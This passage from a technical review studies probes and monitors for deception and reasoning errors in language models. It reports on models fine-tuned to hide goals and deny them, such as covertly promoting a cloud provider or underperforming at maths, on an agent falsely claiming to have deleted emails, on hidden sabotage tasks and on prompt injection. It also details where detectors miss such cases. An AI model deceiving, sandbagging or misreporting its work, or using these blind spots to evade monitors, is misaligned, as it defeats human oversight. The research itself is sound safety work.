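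The result in the last row of the table is also optimistic, because Luikham found the combination of layer and probe by testing on spontaneous deception. It comes from layer 35, with a probe trained on the last token of the prompt and applied to the response. The same kind of probe was no better than chance at layers 20 and 25. Instructed data could not have revealed this difference between layers, because probes trained and tested on instructed responses were perfect at all five layers tested.

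Probes that classified the type of deception transferred much worse than probes that only detected deception. Luikham trained probes to sort responses into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The probe trained on instructed responses identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but more than 99% of honest answers. A probe trained on spontaneous responses and tested on instructed ones was at least 92% accurate for every class. All of these results come from one model and from scenarios that a language model wrote.

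### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The strongest evidence against the need for targeted probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. Nearly all the falsehoods are "contextual", meaning the conversation contains the evidence against them, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. A few instead contradict well-known facts. Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply.

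Besides linear probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained an "axial" probe, a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and from all tokens of the final exchange. In many tests, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the conversation and supplied both answers, "Yes" and "No". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers as the final score, which cancels any tendency to score a whole conversation high or low.

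They then tested the probes on "introspective" falsehoods, which nobody can identify from the conversation alone because the label depends on what the model believes. In one test, models from Chinese developers answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The axial probe had a recall of at least 86% on deceptive answers from four Qwen models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, using a threshold that flags 5% of honest training-style examples.

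In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave the model a hint pointing to another answer. If the model switched and then denied relying on the hint, it was lying. On seven of the nine models, the axial probe flagged 53–97% of these lies at an FPR of 0–7%. On the two weakest models, its FPR was at least 20%. When the model's written reasoning was removed, the linear probes flagged at most 42% of the lies on any model, so probe design made a large difference in this test.

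The probes also worked on agents that carried out a hidden task alongside their assigned one. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor that read the agent's actions. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe that pools activations over layers and tokens flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps than that monitor did. But the agents were instructed to do the hidden task, so these results don't show how well the probes would detect sabotage that an agent chose by itself.

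In a follow-up experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the variety of the training data or its size was responsible by changing the number of sources while keeping the number of examples fixed. With 39,000 examples, moving from 14 sources to 28 changed the mean AUROC on hidden tasks by at most 0.005, whereas adding examples kept improving it. This is some evidence against needing a separate probe for every type of deception. However, 19 of the 28 sources are existing datasets with a question added at the end, so the sources may contain fewer kinds of deception than their number suggests.

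### Denials of a hidden goal

Two models can deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other falsely. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Cooney and colleagues had built seven of them. For each version, the probe had to distinguish false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of the other versions' goals, with the model's written reasoning removed.

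The last column of the table is a baseline that needs no probe. It compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it responded truthfully.

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe: AUROC | Recall at 2% FPR | Model's own answer: recall at 2% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud provider, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
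| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Is uncritical towards Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Favours itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Underperforms at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

On the model that favours itself, the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 but misses 83% of the model's lies at this threshold. Median recall across the eight models is 40% for the probe and 39% for the model's own answer. Each threshold also comes from the same model's honest denials, which an auditor could not identify without knowing the model's goal.

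The Bird Labs model shows how much recall can depend on the situation. Its prompt ends with a line that marks the user as an enterprise or free-tier customer. The model recommended renting from the fictional Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers' questions about graphics processors, and never recommended it to free-tier customers. It denied to both groups that it had a goal of recommending Bird Labs, and the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier customers.

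The 2% is not clearly a failure, because the model's denial to free-tier customers may be honest. Training had kept its behaviour with them close to the original model's, so it pursues no hidden goal in those conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues say its free-tier "persona" might be described as believing it has no goal. But the model would still promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers, and an auditor who questioned it only as a free-tier user would probably get no warning.

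The probe's failure on the mathematics model is harder to explain. This model answers mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in other languages, and the probe caught 13 of its 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when somebody simply asks about it. As evidence, they note that a much larger detector, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, caught only 18 of the 282 lies at the same FPR. When the conversation first included an example of the model underperforming on a mathematics question, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

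There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. First, the experiment kept only lies in which the model had revealed the goal in its written reasoning, for example by writing that it was "trained to underperform on math questions in English", so it represented the goal in some form just before denying it. Second, the added example puts a wrong answer in the conversation, and that answer contradicts the denial. This makes the lie partly contextual, like the lies in the training data, so the higher AUROC does not show that the model's belief had changed.

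In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss why it is hard to establish that a model is lying. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what a model believes, which would make a supposed lie sincere. Cooney and colleagues add that showing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. Tests that require such proof therefore leave out lies where no method reveals the model's belief, and these may be the hardest for a probe to detect.

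### Which changes reduced recall

Probes trained on a single pair of instructions lost the most performance when the type of lie changed. Natarajan and colleagues measured this only as AUROC, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.374 cannot give useful recall at a low FPR. Probes with broader training were less affected by the type of lie. On the larger models, the axial probe trained on contextual falsehoods still detected most lies about politics and exam hints.

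Recall also depended on how researchers elicited the lies. It fell when probes were trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, but not when the order was reversed. An experiment by Cooney and colleagues suggests that probes can perform even worse when a model has been fine-tuned to lie. Their probe uses the model's answer to "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, was 0.85 when a prompt told an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. Across the models fine-tuned to hide something, the median was 0.65. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues was already near chance on the prompted version, so the unfamiliar behaviour was enough to make it fail even without fine-tuning.

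Recall was lowest on the free-tier and mathematics denials, at 2% and 5%. It is uncertain whether the model believed it had a hidden goal when it made them. If it did not, the denials were not lies, so the probe was correct not to flag them, and no deception probe could have revealed the goal from them. An auditor would then need to put the model in a situation where it pursues the goal, which requires some idea of what the goal is.

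## Correctness labels that merge different failures

A probe can also miss types of error that were in its training data. Most correctness probes are trained with a single label, "wrong answer", which covers every type of error. Their weights follow the average difference between wrong and correct answers, and a rare type of error contributes little to that average. In the earlier three-coordinate example, suppose that 90% of the training errors shift the activations by (2, 0, 0) and 10% by (0, 2, 0). The average shift is then (1.8, 0.2, 0). A probe with weights along this average flags 63% of the common errors but only 8% of the rare ones at a 5% FPR.

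Some errors may also leave activations that look much like those of a correct answer, and a probe will tend to miss them even if they are common. Every error gets the same label, "wrong answer", so researchers have to sort the wrong answers in some other way to identify these errors.

### Three ways for a reasoning attempt to fail

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers by whether the model could still have recovered. They gave 35,854 hard mathematics problems to the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model Qwen3 (4B and 8B). Each model wrote 144,000 attempts, or traces, and about 17% of the 8B model's traces ended in a wrong answer.

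They cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. A prefix is the problem plus the steps written so far, and its continuation value V(t) is the probability that the model gets the right answer if it continues from step t. To estimate this, Subhnil and colleagues had the model write 8 or 16 new continuations from roughly every second step and counted how many succeeded. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at the current step or any later one:

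V\*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

V\* never rises as the trace goes on. A prefix counts as unrecoverable when V\* is 0.1 or less. With 8 continuations per step, this means none succeeded from that point on. With 16, a prefix can count as unrecoverable even if one continuation succeeds at a step.

In a capability gap, V\* is 0.1 or less before the model writes anything. In a near miss, V\* stays above 0.1 to the end, so the model could still have reached the right answer from its last step. In a single-step failure, which the paper calls a PIT, V\* starts above 0.1 and drops to 0.1 or less at a particular step.

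Suppose a trace has continuation values of 0.5, 0.06, 0.4, 0 and 0 at steps 0 to 4. The best reachable values are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the fatal step is step 3. The dip at step 1 does not count because the model's chances recover at step 2.

These labels depend on how the continuations were generated and scored. Subhnil and colleagues stopped each continuation at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000, so some problems labeled as capability gaps may just have long solutions. A continuation also counts as a success if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning.

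### Recall by failure type

The main detector in the study is a "confidence probe", a small transformer that reads activations from two layers at each step and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. Its only training label was whether that answer was correct. On unseen problems, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.81.

A classifier that used no activations reached an AUROC of 0.77 using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, how long its sentences were and where the answer appeared. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to credit a probe with using information in the activations only if it beat the best such baseline by 0.05, and the confidence probe did not. Still, adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.04, so the probe adds some information that these features lack.

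A wrong trace counted as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Failure type | Share of wrong traces (8B) | Missed (8B) | Missed (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% | 72% |
| Single-step failure | 38% | 81% | 71% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% | 49% |

Overall recall for the 8B model is only about 22%, partly because of the cutoff. Most traces are correct, so a well-calibrated probe seldom puts the chance of success below 50%. But the cutoff does not explain why the probe misses some types of failure more than others. Given a random single-step failure and a random near miss, the probe rates the single-step failure as more likely to be correct 76% of the time.

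This order is backwards. At the end of a near miss, the model has more than a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, while at the end of a single-step failure it has at most 10%. A perfect estimate of the chance of success would therefore rank every near miss above every single-step failure. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the training loss is lowest when the probe outputs the average label for the activations it has read. That average equals V(t) if the activations keep all the information in the prefix that is relevant to the outcome.

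One possible explanation is that after a fatal step the model often works towards a wrong answer as steadily as it would towards a right one, whereas after a near miss it is still uncertain. The paper does not test this explanation. However, the probe did not simply learn the most common type of failure, since it detects near misses best and they are the rarest of the three types.

Part of the gap in miss rates between single-step failures and near misses has more ordinary causes. When Subhnil and colleagues adjusted for trace length, problem difficulty, answer position and the best reachable value at the start, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the 8B model. For the 4B model, it shrank from 22 points to less than 4, below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. They did not measure which failures the text classifier missed, so it may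 have the same weakness.

### How the training target changes the order

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe, the "combined" probe, on activations from the same layers, and it ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order. It rated a single-step failure as more likely to be correct than a near miss 40% of the time, compared with 76% for the confidence probe.

The likely reason is the training target. The confidence probe's target is 0 for every wrong trace, so its labels don't distinguish one failure from another. For the combined probe, the target at each tested step of a wrong trace is the share of continuations that succeeded. By definition, this share at the last tested step is above 0.1 for a near miss and at most 0.1 for a single-step failure, so training pushes the near miss's score up. However, the combined probe can also look ahead to later steps, weights the steps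 differently, and follows a different training schedule. Subhnil and colleagues did not test the effect of the target alone.

The activations therefore contain information about the type of failure that the confidence probe did not use in this way. A third probe, trained only on continuation results from near misses and single-step failures, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.91. That figure mostly measures how well the probe fits its own target, and it was not compared with a text baseline. The combined probe was also slightly worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, by 0.025 in AUROC. Better labels can change which known failures a detector misses, but here they required thousands of extra reasoning tokens per trace.

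Telling capability gaps from single-step failures was harder. The confidence probe missed both at nearly the same rate, so Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to separate them. Its input came from transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output with sparse features, much as an SAE reconstructs an activation. For the 8B model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the best baseline without activations. The same kind of classifier reached only 0.65 on ordinary activations, so these were less useful here than information such as the wording of the question. The classifier also needs a finished trace already known to be wrong.

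### Finding the fatal step

A monitor would be more useful if it could point to the step at which a trace became unrecoverable. Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that looks only at the number of steps L in the trace:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

They fitted the single number f on other problems. The rule works fairly well because fatal steps tend to come late, typically about three quarters of the way through the 8B model's traces. A prediction counted as a hit if it fell within two steps of the labelled step.

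For the 4B model, a probe trained directly on the fatal steps and given the whole finished trace scored 46.3%, compared with 46.9% for the length rule, and did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested was trained on continuation results, and it scored 43%, compared with 50% for the rule. The confidence probe also gave little sign of the fatal step. For the 8B model, its estimated chance of success was only 0.005 lower there than at other steps at a similar depth, which suggests that monitors that update their estimate at each step may miss the fatal step too.

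The activations may still contain the location of the fatal step. In each run, for about a third of the 4B traces, either the probe or the length rule found that step and the other missed it, so the probe was not merely measuring length. The average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels hide much of the signal. Two sets of continuations gave different failure types for 84 of 815 traces. In about half of all traces, a padding error also caused the activation meant for the last step to be taken from an earlier one.

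A monitor that runs while the model is still writing also cannot compute V\*, which depends on steps that do not exist yet. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of success from some prefix, because one continuation in ten contains an idea that raises the chance to 50%. The prefix counts as recoverable if the trace takes that route and still ends in a wrong answer, but not if it takes another route. The activations up to that point are the same in both cases, so no detector could determine the right label from them.

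Subhnil and colleagues state this formally. For any prediction f that depends only on the prefix s,

E[(V\* − f)²] = E[Var(V\* | s)] + E[(E[V\* | s] − f)²]

A better f can shrink the second term but not the first, which is the variation in V\* among traces that share a prefix. An exact prediction is possible only if this variation is zero. It can be zero even when the outcome is uncertain. For example, if the model's chance of success stays at p until it writes the final answer, V\* is p whatever that answer is.

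Subhnil and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not explain the results above. Their probe trained on fatal steps had access to finished traces, which contain the later steps, and they did not measure how much V\* varies for a given prefix.

### Factual errors and admitted uncertainty

Research on hallucinations also merges different failures. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

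Kim and colleagues propose a test for sorting wrong answers. They ask the model the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, the original error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from an experiment in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If the model answers no version correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". If it answers none correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they call this "expressed uncertainty" and do not count it as a hallucination.

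The labels depend on how many paraphrases someone tries when looking for a right answer. Another paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. In the reported tests, the labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

They applied the test to 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using short factual questions and two models, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 12 billion. Seven of the methods detect errors by measuring uncertainty from the model's internal states, its words or how much its answers vary. The table gives their average results. In the columns marked "invited", one of the instructions used for sorting told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

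| Type of wrong answer | Share | Mean score | Missed | Share (invited) | Mean score (invited) | Missed (invited) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 0.43 | 36% | 64% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 0.54 | 34% | 4% | 0.42 | 50% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 23% | 32% | 0.57 | 31% |

Expressed uncertainty gets the highest score in both cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors mostly measure uncertainty that the model expresses, and they treat a high score on these cases as a failure.

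That judgement seems too harsh for the invited version. The detectors saw only the original question in both versions, so the invitation changed how Kim and colleagues sorted the errors but not what the detectors judged. The invitation raised the share of wrong answers that expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%, so in nearly all of these cases the model admitted doubt only when invited to. A user who asked the original question would probably have received a confident wrong answer, and flagging it would have been useful.

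More worryingly, the detectors missed on average half of the errors that the model kept making even when it could say it did not know. These were only 4% of wrong answers, and the miss rate varied widely across the seven methods (standard deviation 34 percentage points), so some detectors did far better than the average.

Activations helped most with the persistent errors. Methods that used internal states detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions, and better than methods based on verbal uncertainty or consistency between answers did. This is some evidence for probing a model when its words express no doubt, but only four methods used internal states, and one of them also counted as a verbal-uncertainty method.

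### Hard problems and bad attempts

The label "wrong answer" also merges hard problems with bad attempts at manageable ones. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a linear probe to predict whether a written solution to a math problem was wrong. The probe had an AUROC of 0.96 on 200 new problems for a 3-billion-parameter model, and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. The 3-billion-parameter model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

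A probe on the first step of the solution reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues see this gap as evidence that the model detects its own errors and conceals them. But the activation at that step also draws on the problem statement, which the word classifier did not have, so much of the probe's advantage could come from recognising hard problems. A stronger text baseline might also have narrowed the gap. Subhnil and colleagues' text classifier reached 0.77, although on a different task and with entire traces as input.

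Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by having the model attempt each of 50 problems five times and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. On the 18 problems with both, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for correct ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores were Gaussian, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65. So the probe responds to the quality of the attempt, but much of its success across different problems probably comes from differences in their difficulty.

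This would also explain why the probe was poor at choosing between solutions. The same model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the probe picked the one with the lowest error score. Its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer among the 12. At least one of the 12 was right for 88% of problems. All 12 solutions share the same problem's difficulty, so a probe that mainly measures difficulty can do little to tell them apart.

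Three other attempts to use the signal brought little or no benefit. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations during generation raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and strong subtraction lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, while asking it to revise only the solutions known to be wrong raised accuracy by 1 point. Finally, Yuan and colleagues replaced or blended activations from a wrong attempt with those from a correct attempt at the same problem. An equal blend reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

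They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The failed corrections support the practical part of this claim, that the probe did not help the model reason better. The blending experiment is weaker evidence about causes, because it made the model's output incoherent and so could not isolate the role of one signal. In one exception, subtracting the error direction in the same experiment raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 15 problems.

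Goel and colleagues likewise used the label "corrupted" both for chains that failed because of the planted number and for chains in which it made no difference. This helps to explain why their probes could not predict failure. The number of steps in a chain scoring above the threshold did not predict failure either.

Much of the corruption signal may also be visible in the text. When Goel and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens, a probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where the average reflects little more than which tokens are in the prompt. Measures of the model's output uncertainty did not exceed 0.70. They did not compare their probes with a classifier that used the prompt text.

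Their repair results varied with the type of error. One method, tested on a 3-billion-parameter model, responded to a probe alarm by having the model redo the previous step and replacing the suspect value with the new one. Across 65 chains, this corrected 21 wrong answers and spoiled 16 right ones. For wrong units, it corrected seven answers and spoiled one, but for percentages taken from the wrong base, it corrected two and spoiled four. These differences are tentative because there were only 9 to 16 chains of each type. If they hold up, an operator would need to know the type of error before choosing a repair, and a probe trained only to separate clean chains from corrupted ones does not identify it.

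## Alarm thresholds and recall for unlabelled error types

Operators can set a detector's threshold without any examples of errors. For a false positive rate of 2%, they score a set of cases known to be clean and pick the value that only 2% of them exceed. This procedure doesn't show how many errors, of known or novel types, will exceed the threshold.

AUROC is also a poor guide to recall at FPRs below 2%, because they make up only a fiftieth of the range over which it averages recall. A detector that catches no errors at FPRs below 2% and all of them above that has an AUROC of 0.98.

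### A high AUROC with low recall

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 477 everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under conditions that pressured them to misreport their work. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted every eligible thread. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions and labelled false claims as falsification, omissions as concealment, and evasive wording as equivocation.

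Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each label. They replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agent that wrote the report. Each run's score was the highest probe score on any of its tokens. The table gives the results on real runs by Gemini models.

| Detector | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | At 2% FPR | At 5% FPR |
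|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three probes | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe's recall rises from 19% to 100% as the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 5%. These figures are rough because the sample is small. A recall of 56.8%, for example, is 21 runs out of 37, and sampling error alone could put the true recall anywhere from about 40% to 73%.

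Including the other two probes added only two deceptive runs to the evaluation, yet the number detected at 2% FPR fell from 21 to 14. The combined detector raises an alarm when any of its probes passes its threshold, so each probe presumably needed a stricter threshold to keep false alarms at 2%. Watching for more types of deception therefore lowered recall on the common type. Two runs are too few to estimate recall on concealment or equivocation.

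### How many alarms are real

Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, 100 of which contain errors, and a detector has the falsification probe's 57% recall at a 2% FPR. The detector would catch 57 errors and wrongly flag about 2,000 clean responses.

| FPR | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

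Tightening the threshold from a 2% to a 1% false-positive rate lowers precision, because it halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the errors caught. At 57% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.06% for half the alarms to be real.

The detector is still useful to someone who can review every flagged response. The 2,055 flagged responses contain 57 errors, while the same number of randomly chosen responses would contain about two. But a system that blocked every flagged response would block 35 good ones for each bad one.

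### What counts as one case

The calculation above assumes that recall and FPR both apply to a single response. In Zhang and colleagues' results, recall is the share of deceptive runs that the probe flags, but FPR is the share of neutral turns, and a run averages 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an FPR of 2% per turn would flag

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of clean runs. With 100 deceptive runs in 100,000, that means about 27,600 false alarms, and precision drops to 0.2%.

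False alarms within a run are unlikely to be independent, since an odd task may set off the probe at every turn. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), if a case has n chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the FPR for the whole case lies between p and np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). With ten chances at 5% each, the FPR is about 40% under independence but could be as low as 5%, so operators have to measure it on whole cases.

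Gao tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results of an agent's tools. A 7-billion-parameter agent attempted each case ten times. The probes used its activations just after it received the hidden instructions to predict whether it would carry them out. Gao set thresholds so that safe attempts would raise an alarm in at most 5% or 10% of cases. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. But of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, the probe caught such an attempt in none at the 5% threshold and in four at the 10% threshold.

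Ten attempts per case is a demanding standard, which Gao describes as a stress test. Probes did better on two other datasets with one input or request per case. Combined with text-based features, they had AUROCs of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests and 0.935 for predicting refusals. Recall at the 5% threshold was 64% for high-stakes requests and 72% for refusals.

Choosing a detector by AUROC can favour the one that performs worse at the alarm threshold. When Gao retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on FPRs below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

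### Thresholds in a new setting

A threshold keeps its FPR only if clean cases continue to produce similar scores. In the AgentDojo experiment, Gao set thresholds on 100 clean cases and tested them on cases with different user tasks. A threshold meant to flag at most 10% of clean cases flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate this high would have been below 0.2%, so the change of tasks is a more likely cause than chance. An operator would see more alarms, but would have to review them to tell whether errors had become more common.

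Even in an unchanged setting, a low FPR requires a minimum number of clean cases. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m of them. The true FPR exceeds α only if none of the m cases came from the top-scoring fraction α of all clean cases, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this below 5%, an operator needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Setting an alarm threshold requires 59 clean cases for a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% and 299 for an FPR of 1%. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent clean cases and therefore set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

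### Probes in production

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, sets each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The probes were trained on short prompts, but the tests included malicious requests hidden in code within prompts of up to about a million tokens.

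| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short request until it hardly affects the score. Taking the highest moving average avoids this, but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to produce a high value, as with the agent runs above. The third design, a small neural network that weights the tokens in each window, largely avoided both problems. Training a different probe directly on long prompts also worked, but raised training costs 22-fold.

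The third design still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Results like these informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Google can combine these probes with a language model that checks uncertain cases. In tests, sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

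This arrangement can miss novel attacks. The system sends only prompts with intermediate probe scores to the language model, and accepts low-scoring prompts without a second check. If the probe gives a new kind of attack a low score, the system accepts it, even if the language model would have detected it.

### Recall with an unknown type

Overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each type of error. With K known types and one novel type u,

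R = s₁R₁ + … + s_K R_K + sᵤRᵤ

where each s is a type's share of all errors and each R is the recall on that type. Labelled examples give estimates of R₁ to R_K. Neither sᵤ nor Rᵤ is known. If recall on the known types is 80% and novel errors make up 30% of the total, overall recall could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. Without a limit on sᵤ, the 80% guarantees nothing.

Among N errors, about N·sᵤ·Rᵤ are novel and raise an alarm, where sᵤ is the share of errors that are novel and Rᵤ is the detector's recall on them. Reviewers who check the alarms learn only this product, not sᵤ or Rᵤ separately. If they find ten novel errors, there could have been 12 in total or 1,000.

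### Leaving out one type at a time

Researchers usually simulate a novel error type by leaving a known one out of training. Goel and colleagues ran such a test on arithmetic errors. Their probes passed, with a perfect AUROC on two of the five omitted types, but the test did not measure recall at a threshold chosen beforehand.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the recall of a linear probe on an 8-billion-parameter model for malicious prompts at a fixed threshold. Fomin merged two of 18 datasets, then left out each dataset in turn and trained the probe on the rest. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on the omitted datasets. Its recall ranged from 42.8% to 98.9% on the six omitted datasets that contained only malicious prompts. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 17.4% on omitted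 datasets of harmless prompts and was highest for ordinary business emails.

The result also depends on how much data researchers leave out of training. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of plainly harmful requests. When Fomin omitted one at a time, the probe classified 71.1% of the omitted requests correctly. Omitting both reduced this to 44.6%, apparently because training on one had helped the probe recognise the other. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, omitting the whole category made much less difference (70.8% against 69.8%).

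*Latent Undertow* (2026) extends Fomin's test to 29 datasets and five probe designs. At the default threshold of 0.5, every design got fewer than 3% of cases right on one omitted dataset. The paper attributes this to a shift in the scale of the scores. A probe could still rank cases well after such a shift, but an operator would need known cases from the new setting to find a threshold that works.

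Each omitted dataset is only one example of a new type, so these tests can't precisely predict recall on the next dataset, even with thousands of prompts per dataset. If a seventh malicious dataset came from the same pool as Fomin's six, recall on it would have a one in seven chance of being lower than on any of the others. A truly novel type may not come from that pool, since these tests include only types that somebody has already thought to collect.

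### Planted errors

Operators can also plant errors in a running system and count how many trigger an alarm. This tests the whole process, including the threshold and the way the detector combines token scores. The Gemini tests did this with long prompts, which exposed a failure that short attacks had not. Other researchers plant the error in the model itself, for example by fine-tuning "quirky" models to answer wrongly under a chosen condition.

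Operators measure recall on errors they planted, which may be easier to detect than natural ones. A detector that misses an obvious planted error will probably miss natural errors of the same kind, but catching planted errors is weaker evidence that it will catch natural ones.

### Random audits and the rule of three

A random audit does not depend on anybody's list of error types. Reviewers check randomly chosen responses, whatever their scores, and record which of the errors they find had raised an alarm. Suppose the detector missed none of n errors. If its true miss rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives

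p ≈ 3/n

because ln(0.05) is about −3. This is the rule of three, and it uses the same arithmetic as Gao's minimum number of clean cases. If a detector misses none of 300 audited errors, its miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

The bound applies to the average over all types. A type that makes up 1% of errors has a 95% chance of appearing among the 300, but a rarer type could easily be absent, and the detector might miss every case of it.

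The 300 cases also have to be errors. With one error per 1,000 responses, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 responses to find that many. Checking 300 unflagged responses takes far less work but shows much less about recall. In the earlier example, the detector leaves 97,945 responses unflagged at a 2% FPR. If reviewers check 300 of these and all are correct, up to 1% of the rest could still be wrong, which is about 980 missed errors. With 57 errors caught, recall could be as low as 5.5%.

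### Capture-recapture

A second detector gives another way to estimate how many errors remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the same calculation for two inspectors. The calculation uses the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found.

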